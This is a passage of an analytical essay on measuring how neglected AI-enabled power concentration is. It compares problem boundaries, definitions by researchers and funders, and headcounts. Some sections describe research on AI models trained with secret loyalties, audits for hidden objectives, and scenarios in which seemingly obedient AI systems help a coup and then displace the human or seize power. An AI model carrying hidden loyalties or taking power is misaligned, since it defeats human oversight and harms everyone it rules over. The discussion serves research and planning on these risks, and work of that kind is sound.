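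On this model, a recruit should look only at a field's headcount and a donor only at its budget. That conflicts with 80,000 Hours' rule of scoring a field by whichever resource is more plentiful. Under that rule, a field with $1 billion a year and 1,000 staff scores 4 because of its money, but a recruit would do better to use the score of 6 that its staff alone would give it.

### Counting the people on each solution

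Linsefors and Amber Dawn (2023), in *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*, propose counting the people or dollars that go to a particular solution. They point out that 80,000 Hours' example of a crowded opportunity, the mass immunisation of children, is a solution rather than a problem. If charities spent just as much on disease but ignored vaccines, disease would still be a crowded problem, but vaccination would be an excellent opportunity that almost nobody was pursuing.

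Their main example is nuclear war. Governments and donors spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on preventing it, but only a small fraction of that amount on limiting the damage from a nuclear winter, when soot in the atmosphere would block sunlight and ruin harvests. The organisation ALLFED researches food sources that don't depend on sunlight. Anyone who looked only at total spending on nuclear risk would conclude that the field was fairly well funded and could miss ALLFED's work.

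Crowded fields may have many such gaps. Arepo checked Wikipedia's list of 76 animal charities based in the United Kingdom and found that only 4 seemed to focus on factory farming, which Arepo and most effective altruists regard as by far the most important near-term problem in the area. Efforts to defend democracy could have a similar gap in work on advanced AI.

But narrow counts can be wrong too. Linsefors and Amber Dawn also wrote that preserving rainforests was among the most effective responses to climate change and that only a "lonely few organizations" worked on it. The commenter jackva called this "very wrong empirically", replying that almost nothing in climate philanthropy is as well funded as natural solutions, and that conservation philanthropy may be larger than all climate philanthropy put together. Most likely, Linsefors and Amber Dawn were thinking of groups that describe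 their work as climate work, while much of the money for forests is classed as conservation. The narrower the solution, the easier it is to miss people who do the same work under another name. For example, someone counting researchers on secret loyalties would need to look among computer security researchers who study hidden triggers in AI models.

An empty niche may also be empty for a good reason. Another commenter on the same post, DirectedEvolution, works with aptamers, which are molecules that bind to particular targets, and was interviewing for a job at a start-up that builds biosensors from them. Almost no other companies made aptamer biosensors, but the start-up also competed with a great many companies selling other assays, or tests that measure a substance, because customers want the measurement and may not care how a company gets it.

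DirectedEvolution therefore distrusts neglected solutions in crowded fields a little more than neglected fields, since more people have had the chance to try the solution and reject it. In the AI case, the small number of specialists is a bad sign if thousands of scholars of coups have thought about AI and turned to other things, but a good sign if they never considered the possibility.

Under the same post, Carl Shulman and Arepo disagreed about how much of the gain from choosing well comes from the problem rather than the solution. Shulman said that giving cash to the world's poorest people does roughly 100 times as much direct good as spending the money in a rich country, and that bednets do over 1,000 times as much. On those figures, choosing to work on global poverty provides two of the three tenfold gains. Arepo objected that a field receiving nearly $200 billion a year in official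 aid is hardly neglected, and that interventions within global health also differ about a hundredfold. Shulman answered that much of this aid serves political goals, and that the world economy is worth over $100 trillion a year. Aid of $200 billion is enormous for a charitable cause but only 0.2% of world output, so whether global poverty counts as neglected depends on the comparison.

A crowded field can even be an attraction. *EA cause areas are just areas where great interventions should be easier to find* suggests that a project that makes other people's work more effective achieves more when there is more of that work to improve. A commenter from Founders Pledge, which advises donors, said the organization chooses climate charities on this basis, looking for groups that can steer society's enormous climate spending towards better uses.

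The same could hold for power concentration. If 100,000 people work against it in all its forms, persuading 1% of them to focus on AI would add 1,000 people, twenty times the 50 specialists in the earlier example. For someone who plans to recruit among lawyers and democracy campaigners, the wider headcount is the number of people they could try to persuade.

### Why people keep problem areas anyway

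Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, accepts much of this. In a comment to Linsefors and Amber Dawn, he described problem areas as sets of solutions that people group together for a purpose, usually because the solutions call for the same knowledge and contacts. 80,000 Hours groups them to help people plan careers, and a foundation groups them so that its staff can specialise. There is no single correct place to stop when narrowing a problem area from international development to global health, malaria, bednets, and finally bednets in one village.

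How narrow a cluster should be depends on how far ahead someone is planning. Narrow clusters allow better targeting but are more likely to become outdated, because the best solutions change. Todd thinks it makes sense to aim at a problem 5, 10 or even 20 years ahead, while a specific solution is usually too narrow for a plan that long. A student who spends five years preparing to run one kind of test for secret loyalties may find that AI companies have changed their systems and made the test useless. Training in AI security and constitutional law would probably still be useful. A donor making a one-year grant has less reason to worry about such changes and can assess the test itself.

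Which problem areas people favour also depends on where they have looked. A commenter on *EA cause areas are just areas where great interventions should be easier to find* said that effective altruism mostly favours areas where somebody has seriously evaluated the opportunities, and that nobody has tried very hard to do this for most of the others. Some of those others deserve to stay ignored because they affect few people or because huge investments have achieved little, but some lack attention simply because the movement had perhaps 150 full-time researchers. A favourable verdict on an area therefore means that good projects are easier to find there. It doesn't guarantee that any given project there is good or that projects elsewhere are bad.

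The word "neglected" is more useful when it compares a problem with something the chooser might actually work on instead. Almost every problem is neglected compared with what it should receive in a perfect world, or with a related problem that receives more resources, since there is nearly always one. But a researcher deciding between AI-enabled coups and AI security can compare the openings in those two fields without settling how either compares with the whole of political science. If she means that one job would do more good than the other, she can say so without calling either problem neglected.

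### Tests for a fair boundary

Choosers who still want to compare problems can put some questions to any boundary before trusting the score it produces.

- Did the assessor fix the boundary before seeing the score? Someone who tries five boundaries and publishes the most flattering one has made the result nearly meaningless. The boundary should also stay put afterwards, whether the assessor is answering critics or raising money.
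- Are the rivals equally narrow? If the rival is "global health", the assessor should first pick out its most promising part.
- Do the stakes match what the newcomer will do? Someone who invents a test for secret loyalties can count the harm that such tests might prevent at every AI company. Someone who applies an existing test at one more company can count only the harm prevented there.
- Would the count find people who use a different name for the same work? Asking specialists in neighbouring fields whom they would include is a cheap check, and it might have caught the mistake about rainforests.
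- Does anyone know why so few people are there? Those same specialists can say whether they considered the work and rejected it, or never thought of it.
- Will the boundary last as long as the decision? One that suits a grant for next year may be far too narrow for a choice of degree.
- Does the ranking survive a small change in the boundary? Suppose that adding AI-assisted surveillance to AI-enabled coups is enough to push the problem below its rivals. The score then depends mainly on where the assessor drew the line, and the chooser would do better to estimate the value of the particular job or grant on offer.

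## Where researchers and funders draw the boundary

Several people and organisations in this field have defined the problem or written rules for what they will fund. They agree that AI could let a few people take control of a great deal, but disagree about how much control is enough to count, whether anyone has to plan it, and how large a part AI must play. An antitrust lawyer's work can therefore be central under one boundary and irrelevant under another.

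Five documents are directly comparable. Davidson and colleagues wrote about coups, a single route to concentrated power. 80,000 Hours combines three routes: power grabs, economic forces and "epistemic interference", meaning the loss of most people's ability to understand events and act together. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, the AI governance researchers Stead and Hobbs require that AI enable someone to acquire power, that this power disempower a majority of people, and that the result become entrenched. The other two are calls for grant applications: the Future of Life Institute's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration* (2024) and Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* (2026).

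| Source | Who may hold the power | How extreme it must be | Must anyone intend it? | What AI must contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | One person or a small group, most likely a head of state, military officials or the leaders of an AI project | Control of a country | Yes, by the end | Systems that surpass top human experts at the skills needed to seize power |
| 80,000 Hours | A small group of humans | The power to make all the important decisions about the future | No | Automation of much human work, with the best systems in few hands |
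| Stead and Hobbs | A single actor or small group, which may be a company or a country | Severe and irreversible disempowerment of most people | Not a plan, but someone must use the power | Unequal access to AI, or unequal gains from it |
| Future of Life Institute | A few organisations, companies or people, or in one scenario AI itself | Dominance over resources, information or government | No | A central place in either the problem or the remedy |
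| Longview Philanthropy | A small group of people | Durable control over everyone else's lives | Usually | Advances beyond the systems of mid-2026 |

The three definitions did not arise independently. Hadshar co-wrote the coups report, wrote the 80,000 Hours profile and commented on a draft by Stead and Hobbs. Where the definitions agree, they may partly reflect the thinking of one small circle. In *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar called her profile an "interim overview" of a risk she hoped people would come to understand much better, and she did not claim to speak for a consensus.

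### How much power is enough

If the president of a small country used loyal military robots to dissolve parliament and rule alone, Davidson and colleagues would count it as an AI-enabled coup. It would not automatically meet the 80,000 Hours definition, because no single institution today makes all the important decisions, "not even the most powerful government in the world". For 80,000 Hours, seizing one government may be a step towards extreme concentration, or the last step if power is already very concentrated.

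The coups report therefore covers fewer routes than the profile but also includes less severe cases. Some coups would qualify for the single-route count but not the AI-specific count, so the first is not simply a subset of the second. The two overlap most in the country that leads in AI, where, according to Davidson and colleagues, a successful coup could eventually give the coup's leaders control over the rest of the world.

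Stead and Hobbs also require entrenchment and describe several ways it could happen. A ruler might no longer need generals and officials who could turn on him, or ordinary people might lose the bargaining power their labour gives them. A country's lead in AI might keep growing until no rival could challenge it, and values built into AI systems could outlive the ruler who chose them. Society might also become unable to function without the systems that keep the ruler in place.

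A brutal regime that collapsed when its leader died would fail this test. The test makes sense as a definition of the worst outcomes, but it is hard to use for counting the people working on the problem, because someone trying to prevent a coup cannot know how long the resulting regime would last.

The Future of Life Institute's call sets a lower threshold. In it, power can mean owning a decisive share of the world's resources, controlling public attention and the media, or having a firm grip on political authority. The call warns of corporate monopolies "crushing economic freedom" as well as governments that use AI for surveillance. A company could gain such a monopoly while elections continued and courts still worked.

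80,000 Hours puts existing tyranny and inequality outside its boundary, although it calls them a problem in their own right. Almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, and the three richest men are worth around $1 trillion. But 80,000 Hours notes that power is still fairly widely spread, with no country earning more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earning as much as 1%. It also leaves the many people who work against "more moderate" concentration out of its count. Excluding both today's harms and the people who fight them means that the stakes and the headcount cover the same problem, as a fair calculation requires.

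### Whether someone has to plan it

A coup needs somebody to carry it out, though Davidson and colleagues think the most plausible plotters would start out wanting much less power. In their report, mass unemployment matters mainly because turmoil makes coups more likely, and a government's reliance on revenue from AI companies matters because it leaves citizens less able to resist one.

80,000 Hours counts economic forces as a route to power concentration in their own right. One company or country might grow richer than the rest of the world combined and then bypass existing institutions. People might also come to rely on AI advisers that favour the companies that built them. This bias could arise unintentionally if nobody thought carefully about how training could skew the advice.

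An economist who studies democracy after the automation of work would therefore be studying a background condition under the coups report, but the problem itself under the 80,000 Hours profile. Longview Philanthropy would also consider funding her, because one of its twelve priority areas is "political economy for a changed world", which includes falling wages and governments that no longer depend on their citizens for revenue. Most of its account of the problem, though, concerns people who replace their subordinates with AI, keep the best systems to themselves or build models loyal only to them.

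Stead and Hobbs's definition is ambiguous here. They say power acquired through AI causes harm only when someone exercises it in a way that disempowers others. But their examples of economic disempowerment include large-scale loss of income from work, which could result from thousands of separate decisions by employers, none of whom has much power. A strict reading of the definition excludes that case, while a looser one would bring in a good part of labour economics.

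### How much of the problem has to be about AI

Davidson and colleagues are concerned with AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, including AI that can control robots that replace soldiers. Stead and Hobbs see more of the problem in present conditions. They note that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. None of this is extreme concentration by their definition, but it could determine who gains from later advances.

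Longview Philanthropy asks applicants not to "fixate" on the AI of mid-2026. For autonomous weapons, it is more interested in how future systems could concentrate power than in current disputes about humanitarian law. It applies this rule less strictly to surveillance. Longview thinks near-ubiquitous surveillance may already be achievable in advanced economies, and it would consider funding work on requiring governments to disclose the data they buy from commercial brokers, a requirement that would be useful even if AI stopped improving.

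Its call also draws the boundary more narrowly for the threat than for the defence. Applicants must address the extreme, AI-driven case, and work on AI safety, present-day inequality or technology policy in general does not qualify by itself. But the defence does not have to be specific to AI, because many checks and balances work against any attempt to take power. For example, a project to train the inspectors general who investigate government departments could qualify if the applicant explained how they would restrain officials who use AI.

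The Future of Life Institute is less open to old remedies. In its call, it says that projects that "simply double-down on existing anti-concentration mechanisms" would probably not be compelling, and it asks for new approaches to the problems AI creates. It would probably also reject projects that dismiss the rapid growth in AI's abilities. The call therefore describes a broad problem but invites a much narrower set of projects. Someone who judged the stakes by the broad problem but counted only the people working on eligible projects would make the field look more neglected than it is.

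A funding rule is a poor substitute for a definition of the problem. A grantmaker may reject ordinary antitrust work because others already fund it, or because it wants to try something new, and still believe that the work reduces the risk of power concentration. Longview, for example, rejects proposals that aim to influence elections, although elections plainly affect who holds power. It also notes that most of its priority areas already have active research communities, whose members would not appear in a count of grant recipients.

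*Artificial Power*, a report by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, describes AI as "fundamentally about concentration of power in the hands of Big Tech". This view of the problem includes cases where no one seizes a government and no future system surpasses human experts. The report finds the same pattern in older automated systems for banking, hiring and criminal justice, which strengthen the organisations that use them and leave the people assessed with little chance to object.

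The report also doubts that AI works well. Those doubts look weaker now, but its argument doesn't depend on them, because more capable AI would give the same companies more power. On this view, the field already includes antitrust enforcers, trade unions and privacy campaigners, while people who study future coups risk what the AI Now Institute calls a misplaced focus on "the moral quandaries of hypothetical worlds". The report therefore clearly belongs in the technology count.

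### Disagreements among the specialists

People who accept the AI-specific boundary still disagree about what it includes. In *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar reported that some worry mainly about one ruler or a very small group, while others also worry about hundreds or thousands of people with unchecked power. Some fear deliberate power-seeking, and others fear economic incentives that empower a few without anyone aiming for it. Those who fear deliberate seizure disagree about whether the head of an AI company or a head of state is more likely to do it.

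The number of rulers people worry about affects which work seems relevant. One person could hardly end up in charge without a power grab, so anyone who fears a single dictator has reason to focus on coups. A ruling class of several thousand could emerge through inherited wealth and political influence, so research on oligarchy and taxation would also count as work on the problem.

Whether a piece of work helps can depend on who might seize power. Stronger government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for an executive to take over, but 80,000 Hours warns that it could also make it easier for officials to do so. Two assessors could therefore both count the same regulator as part of the work on the problem but disagree about whether it reduces or increases the risk.

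Hadshar was also unsure when to intervene. An attempt to take power looks like a power grab late in the process, but earlier it may look like the gradual erosion of checks and balances. If early action works best, judges and election officials who have never thought about AI may be doing some of the most useful work in preventing power grabs.

A commenter on Hadshar's announcement complained that she had left out his preferred remedy, a ban on superintelligence until people know how to make it safe. She replied that power could become dangerously concentrated before superintelligence, so a ban might have to come much sooner. If a ban is a remedy for power concentration, the people campaigning for one should arguably be counted as working on the problem, even if they want it mainly for other reasons.

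### Whether human and AI takeover are separate problems

The largest disagreement Hadshar reports is about AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power for themselves. Some people treat it as a separate risk from a human using AI to take over. Others told her that most scenarios would involve both humans and AI systems seeking power, so it would be hard to tell at the time which was happening. Some added that the difference would hardly matter even once it was clear, because most of the future's value would be lost either way.

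80,000 Hours says there is no clean distinction between human power concentration and AI takeover, but it restricts its profile to human power because some dynamics are specific to humans and because it covers AI takeover elsewhere. Longview's call treats AI safety as an adjacent issue. The Future of Life Institute's account of power concentration, by contrast, includes a scenario that would "leave no human in charge at all".

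Davidson and colleagues described the two threats as closely analogous when they presented their report on the forum LessWrong. Many of the same measures help with both, including audits of AI systems, monitoring for suspicious behaviour and security against tampering. Commenters on the post discussed a case in which AI systems help a man take over a country and leave him in office because a human leader is useful in international politics. He believes he is in charge, but the systems are almost certain to displace him eventually. The commenters did not settle whether this would be a human takeover or an AI takeover.

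If AI takeover and AI-enabled power concentration are one problem, much of AI safety counts as work on it, and the field is far larger than its specialists suggest. But some measures that reduce one danger increase the other. Putting all advanced AI development into a single national project could reduce the risk of AI takeover by limiting reckless competition and improving security. Davidson and colleagues warn that it would also make a coup easier, because outsiders would find it hard to check the project's systems for secret loyalties.

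Research on making AI obey its users has a similar difficulty. A would-be dictator is less likely to attempt a coup with obviously unreliable systems, so making them reliable removes a deterrent. Systems that only seem obedient pose a different danger, because they might help him seize power and then turn against him and take it for themselves.

One commenter under the LessWrong post extended the conflict to a case where a human takeover would destroy 10% of the future's value, an AI takeover would destroy nearly all of it, and the first would prevent the second. Anyone who thought AI takeover more than 10% likely might then prefer a human takeover. Another participant replied that a coup leader would have to trust his AI systems with enormous power, and could not easily use people to supervise them because most people would oppose him. The coup attempt could therefore give misaligned systems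 a chance to take over.

The post's author did not think that work against human takeover usually makes AI takeover more likely, but agreed that people should watch for cases where it does. Such cases are a good reason not to add the two fields' headcounts together. An auditor who checks for hidden objectives can count towards both fields, but someone designing a single national AI project may help with one problem and worsen the other.

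### Three people, six boundaries

The table compares the six sources using three example jobs: an antitrust lawyer suing a technology company over its monopoly in web search, a researcher documenting how the police use location data from phones, and an auditor testing a leading AI model for secret loyalties. None of the sources classifies these jobs, so the table applies their definitions and stated priorities.

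| Source | Antitrust lawyer | Surveillance researcher | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | No | Only as background to coups | Yes |
| 80,000 Hours | No, a more moderate problem | No, a more moderate problem | Yes |
| Stead and Hobbs | Only if the case limits a route to entrenched AI power | Only if the findings bear on such a route | Yes |
| Future of Life Institute | Only with a new approach focused on AI | Yes, if AI is central | Probably |
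| Longview Philanthropy | Unlikely | Yes, if the work looks ahead to stronger AI | Yes |
| AI Now Institute | Yes | Yes | Marginal |

The auditor is the easiest to place. Davidson and colleagues and 80,000 Hours both recommend audits for secret loyalties, and Longview has a priority area for them. Stead and Hobbs list the assignment of "specific loyalties" to AI systems among the ways power could shift almost instantly. The Future of Life Institute does not list such audits among its suggested topics, but they meet its call's requirements to address concentrated power and focus on AI. Only the AI Now Institute has reason to treat the auditor's work as minor, because it thinks people spend too much time asking whether one AI system is good or bad. But it also objects to companies "grading their own homework", and an independent auditor would at least address that complaint.

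The lawyer's place relative to the boundary changes if she moves from the search case to a merger between two leading AI developers. The fictional scenario in the 80,000 Hours profile includes such a merger. The president wants to block it because the combined company would control 60% of the computing power used for American AI. He fails after a council that the company influences produces economic models predicting disaster. Davidson and colleagues want to avoid unnecessary centralisation of AI development and suggest discouraging AI companies from designing their own chips. Both aims are close to ordinary competition policy. Stead and Hobbs also describe an AI developer that becomes economically dominant because of the structure of the market.

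Funders make similar distinctions. A Future of Life Institute grant pays for a framework to help American agencies decide when national security should affect antitrust cases about AI. Antitrust is not one of Longview's twelve areas, but Longview will consider proposals outside them. An antitrust lawyer could also argue that breaking up a developer prevents exclusive access to the best systems.

Even the search case against Google may influence which companies can compete in AI, whether or not the lawyer who brought it intended that. According to the AI Now Institute, the US government's proposed remedies included separating Google from its Chrome browser, and OpenAI offered to buy Chrome. The institute reads the offer as a sign that AI start-ups cannot reach enough customers without the infrastructure of the largest technology companies. Anyone counting lawyers would therefore need to look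 at their cases, because it is very hard to tell from a job title whether a lawyer's work affects AI.

The surveillance researcher's work could fall within most of these boundaries without her changing jobs. The Future of Life Institute has funded a review of laws and programmes on AI-enabled mass surveillance, and Longview Philanthropy wants to prevent governments from using AI to monitor protesters and judges cheaply. Davidson and colleagues describe a head of state who uses surveillance to weaken his opponents on the way to an executive coup. If she added a chapter on what the police could do with much better AI, she could reasonably claim to be working on the AI-specific problem. But most of her research would be unchanged, so a growing headcount could partly reflect people relabelling existing work.

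## How many people work on it under each boundary

A surveillance researcher who adds a chapter on future AI could count as one worker on AI-enabled power concentration if the count includes everyone who does some work on the problem, as a tenth of a worker if it adds up hours, or as none if it includes only people who do nothing else. Published counts rarely use the same rule, so two people can give very different numbers even when they agree about who is doing what.

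### Single routes

Secret loyalties are the easiest route to count because one small organisation, Formation Research, has made them its main subject for now. Its founder, Lamerton, says in *Why Formation Research is working on secret loyalties* (2026) that "very few people" work on them, and his account of how the research began supports this. After Davidson and colleagues published their report on coups in 2025, Lamerton planned a six-week pilot to build a "model organism" of a secret loyalty, which is an AI model deliberately trained to have a fault so that researchers can study it. When he contacted Forethought, its staff, who had recently described the threat, said they were trying to find someone to do technical work on it.

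Forethought introduced Lamerton to others discussing the subject, including Anthropic researcher Fabien Roger, who worked with him after the pilot ended. A few months later, they had the first model organisms of secret loyalty, with help from Davidson and many others.

Formation Research was still hiring its founding team when Lamerton wrote, so it may have had only one or two full-time staff. A few recruits, plus some of the time of collaborators like Roger and Davidson, might bring the total to ten full-time equivalents (two half-time people count as one), which suggests a range of one to ten. The number could also fall, because Lamerton expected the organisation to continue this work for another 6 to 12 months and then perhaps move to something else.

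Other routes have very different numbers of people working on them. Formation Research's *Here Are The Pathways* (2026) maps the ways AI could help make a bad state of the world permanent, and rates how neglected each one is within AI safety research. It rates coups as highly neglected because the threat was described only recently and there has been little experimental work on it. The groups Issue One and Public Citizen track the technology industry's lobbying and spending in the United States, but no organisation seems to specialise in rules to limit the growing political role of AI companies and their executives.

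By contrast, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots coalition, the International Committee of the Red Cross, and research institutes in Stockholm and Washington already work on the issue of autonomous weapons. Much of their work concerns human control over weapons in war. Whether it counts as work against coups again depends on where the boundary is drawn.

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many people work on the risk of AI-enabled coups as a whole. When Davidson and colleagues presented their report in April 2025, they called the risk "much more neglected" than AI takeover but gave no figure.

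### The AI-specific count

In its profile, 80,000 Hours said it knew of a "few dozen people" working to reduce the risk, including those who did so part time. The profile describes funding as of September 2025, so the headcount probably dates from about then. In an estimate published in 2026, a member of EuroSafeAI counted only full-time workers and put the number at perhaps a dozen. The member wrote that most of the work was at Forethought, Formation Research and EuroSafeAI itself, with some scattered elsewhere.

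Both figures can be right, since a field could have a dozen full-time specialists and two dozen people who contribute now and then. The figures also come from different years, so if the later count used a stricter rule, it could hide some growth.

Neither count comes with a list of names, but public staff pages allow a rough check. Forethought's *About us* lists 14 people, nine in research and five in management and operations. They don't all work on power concentration, because Forethought also studies how to control AI systems, how to share the wealth they create, how AI could improve collective reasoning, and what rights digital minds should have. Davidson and Hadshar, who co-wrote the coups report, are the clearest specialists, though they may not work on power concentration full-time.

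EuroSafeAI is harder to count because its programme is broad. Its launch event had five named speakers, including its leader, Zhijing Jin, an assistant professor at the University of Toronto. The event announcement listed EuroSafeAI's focuses as defending democracy, making systems of many interacting AI agents safe, and preventing misuse. EuroSafeAI's *AI Safety Research* describes a similarly wide range of work, including research on how models work internally. Some of the democracy work also falls outside the AI-specific boundary. For example, one project in EuroSafeAI's *Research Line* uses language-processing tools to compare content moderation across countries, which fits better in the technology count.

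The table shows what these sources give under three rules.

| Where people work | Strict | Middle | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | 2 | 4.5 | 14 |
| Formation Research | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| EuroSafeAI | 1.7 | 5 | 5 |
| Elsewhere | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Total | 4.7 | 11.5 | 37 |

The strict column includes the two clearest specialists at Forethought, the founder of Formation Research, and a third of the five EuroSafeAI speakers, since democracy is one of three focuses. The middle column is based on the assumptions that half of Forethought's nine researchers work on the problem, that Formation Research has two full-time staff, as listed in one 2025 tally, and that all five speakers count. Both columns are rough estimates of full-time equivalents.

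The loose column counts heads instead. It includes every member of Forethought's staff, down to the director of operations, and 16 people elsewhere who have had some part in the field:

- Finnveden, the third author of the coups report
- Kulveit and Douglas, who wrote about gradual disempowerment
- Stead and Hobbs, who wrote one of the definitions
- Drago and Laine, who wrote *The Intelligence Curse*, about states that no longer need their citizens' labour
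- Roger, who worked on the secret loyalties experiments
- eight people, besides Davidson, whom Hadshar thanked in *New 80k problem profile* for comments, discussion, disagreement or moral support.

The middle total is close to the dozen, and the loose total is about a few dozen. This is only weak evidence that the two published figures describe the same field, because "half of Forethought" is a guess and a different guess would have given a different total. The strict total of about five is probably too low, since it assumes that nobody outside three organisations works on the problem. The loose total is too high as a measure of effort. If those 37 people spent a third of their time on the problem on average, they would add up to about 12 full-time workers.

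### The AI safety field as a comparison

According to 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, probably about 1,000 people work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and control (limiting the damage if they don't). For many other risks, the number is in the tens. The total for alignment and control is about 80 times the dozen people who work full time on power concentration.

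A September 2025 tally of staff at AI safety organisations reached a similar total by a different method. Its author searched for organisations, visited their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on safety. This gave about 600 full-time equivalents in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, up from the author's estimates of 300 and 100 three years earlier.

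That tally overlaps with the power concentration count. It includes eight people at Forethought and two at Formation Research. It also includes 15 each at the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which belong mostly to the technology count. So comparing 1,100 people with a dozen mostly means comparing a community with a small part of it. Some of the people who could most easily join the smaller group are already in the larger one.

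Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours gave a much lower estimate of around 300 people worldwide working directly on reducing the chance of an AI-related existential catastrophe, about two-thirds of them in technical research. In 2022, a reader asked how the number could be so small after the problem had spent most of a decade at the top of effective altruism's agenda. Hilton replied that he was being strict and counting only direct work, which excluded people who were still training and his own time writing a long profile of the problem. He also left out work on AI ethics and safety problems that did not threaten humanity's survival. He wasn't sure whether to count an AI safety organisation's operations team.

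Hilton's rule would considerably reduce the loose count of people working on power concentration. It would exclude the time Hadshar spent writing her profile and the comments from the people she thanked, and five of Forethought's 14 staff would be doubtful cases.

Hilton also gave a 90% confidence interval of about 100 to 1,500 people, from a third of his estimate to five times it. He used a database of people in the field, which he warned might miss some organisations, count some people twice or include people who had left. Nobody has published a comparable database for AI-enabled power concentration. If the estimate of a dozen full-time workers on that problem is proportionally as uncertain, the true number could be anywhere from 4 to 60.

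### Who the small counts miss

Readers of the 2025 tally soon found errors in both directions. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which was listed with 10 people, thought the right figure for technical staff was about 18. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence said that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there did work specifically relevant to the risks of advanced AI. These errors partly cancel out in a field of 1,100 people, but in a field of a dozen, an error of eight at one organisation would change the total by two-thirds.

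Staff at AI companies are easy to miss because few have "power concentration" in their job titles. Roger would not appear in a list of Formation Research's employees, though Lamerton says the project would not have been as good without him. An engineer who stops colleagues from secretly altering a model is protecting against secret loyalties, even if the company calls the job information security. The tally included 85 technical safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined. If they spent a tenth of their time preventing humans from misusing control of AI, that would be 8.5 full-time equivalents, nearly as many as the middle column without its last three people. Whether to include these staff depends on whether they are trying to solve this problem or doing work for other reasons that also helps with it.

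People working on the problem in governments are even harder to count. Officials may be working out who should be able to command autonomous weapons, or how a legislature could inspect the AI systems used by intelligence agencies. Some of this work would be classified, and the rest might appear only as part of a broader job in procurement or defence, so there is no good basis for guessing the number. But a single 40-person unit in a defence ministry would more than quadruple the full-time count, and people outside the ministry might never hear about it.

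It is also unclear whether to count trainees. ERA Fellowship's *Our Winter 2026 Fellows*, a list of people on a research training programme, includes an undergraduate interested in concentration of power, collusion between AI systems and how well safety training generalises. Hilton's rule would exclude him until he started working on the problem directly, but under a looser rule, any fellowship with a few such people would noticeably enlarge the field.

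Recruitment efforts in 2026 may also have made the counts out of date. Forethought's *Expression of interest (power concentration)* invited newcomers to apply by 1 February for funding, expert advice or help setting up projects, even if they had no concrete plan. Longview Philanthropy's call, which closed on 2 July, offered funding for new teams and organisations. Longview also offered career funding to people who wanted to move into the area. Ten new teams of three would raise the number of full-time workers from 12 to 42, so a list of successful applicants would be more useful than another estimate based on people already known to work in the area.

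There are also reasons to doubt a sudden increase. 80,000 Hours advises most people to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly, because there are few jobs and badly executed projects could backfire. The Coefficient Giving commenter hoped the field would have ten times as many people by 2027, but AI safety grew from about 400 people to 1,100 between 2022 and 2025, and at that pace a tenfold increase would take almost seven years.

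The people doing the counting also mostly know one another. Hadshar, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, works at Forethought, which helped start the secret loyalties project at Formation Research. The person who estimated a dozen works at one of the three organisations named in that estimate. Insiders probably know who works full time in their own circle, but they may know little about, say, a political scientist in Brazil who studies how automation could change military coups. Readers of the AI safety tally pointed out a similar gap, as many Chinese research groups were missing.

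Of the nine people Hadshar thanked for helping with one of the subject's few general introductions, only Davidson is on Forethought's staff page or among the people named at the other two organisations. A count of only those three organisations would miss the other eight. They may not be doing much work on the problem, but this small example shows why a full-time count and a count of everyone involved can differ so much.

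### The technology count

Counting the people who work on technology's current power requires looking elsewhere. In the 2025 tally, the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute each had about 15 relevant staff. In November 2024, a European funder backed eight teams, with 14 people in total, to investigate how large American technology companies dominate the AI market. The European AI & Society Fund's *AI & Market Power* reports the teams' conclusion that concentration in AI markets "is not a future risk" but is already deepening with each investment round and cloud computing deal.

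Those 44 people, from two institutes and one fellowship, already outnumber everyone in the loose AI-specific count. The map from Formation Research adds the American Civil Liberties Union and the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, which lobby for limits on surveillance, as well as Issue One and Public Citizen. Even complete staff numbers for these groups would not help much, because the American Civil Liberties Union, for example, works on many other civil liberties. An employee who defends the right to protest in general may spend only one week a year on facial recognition.

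Any rough estimate has to start from the number of groups. Thirty groups with 15 relevant people each would make 450, and three hundred would make 4,500. The larger figure seems more plausible if the count covers the whole world and includes competition officials who handle technology cases, academics who study online censorship, and journalists who investigate spyware. The field probably has between 500 and 5,000 people. Asking digital rights groups in ten countries how many people do this work, and whom else they would include, could give a better figure.

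Some people would appear on more than one list. A fellow studying market power may also hold a university post, and a researcher at an institute may advise a campaign group. The lists would also overlap with the AI-specific count, because someone who studies current police surveillance may also study what a government could do with much better systems. Counting full-time equivalents would reduce the double counting, but few organisations publish enough about how their staff spend their time.

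### The widest count

The widest count could include judges, election officials, competition lawyers, investigative reporters, trade unionists, human rights campaigners and economists who study inequality, whether or not their work involves AI.

Population gives a rough estimate of how many people work to keep power in check. According to 80,000 Hours, over two billion people live in electoral democracies. If one in 20,000 of them did this work, there would be about 100,000 such people. That rate seems low, because it implies only ten in a city of 200,000, where the courts and newspapers alone might employ that many. At one in 2,000, there would be about a million. People who resist authoritarian governments from inside their own countries would add to either figure.

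The count depends heavily on how much of a person's work must concern concentrated power for that person to be included. A judge may spend nearly all her time on burglaries and divorces, and stop a minister from breaking the law once in ten years. Her independence helps limit the government's power throughout those ten years, but Hilton's rule would probably exclude her because most of her work does not mainly aim to limit power. If only one person in ten met that rule, the widest count would fall to between 10,000 and 100,000.

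People can easily count the small field strictly and the large field loosely without noticing. The large field looks more than 8,000 times bigger if we compare a dozen full-time specialists with 100,000 people who sometimes help to restrain power. It looks 270 times bigger if we compare the 37 people who have had some part in the AI-specific field with the 10,000 whose main work is restraining power. The second comparison counts the large field too strictly, so a fair ratio probably lies between the two. The difference is very large either way, but changing how strictly each field is counted can shift it by a factor of 30 without changing either boundary.

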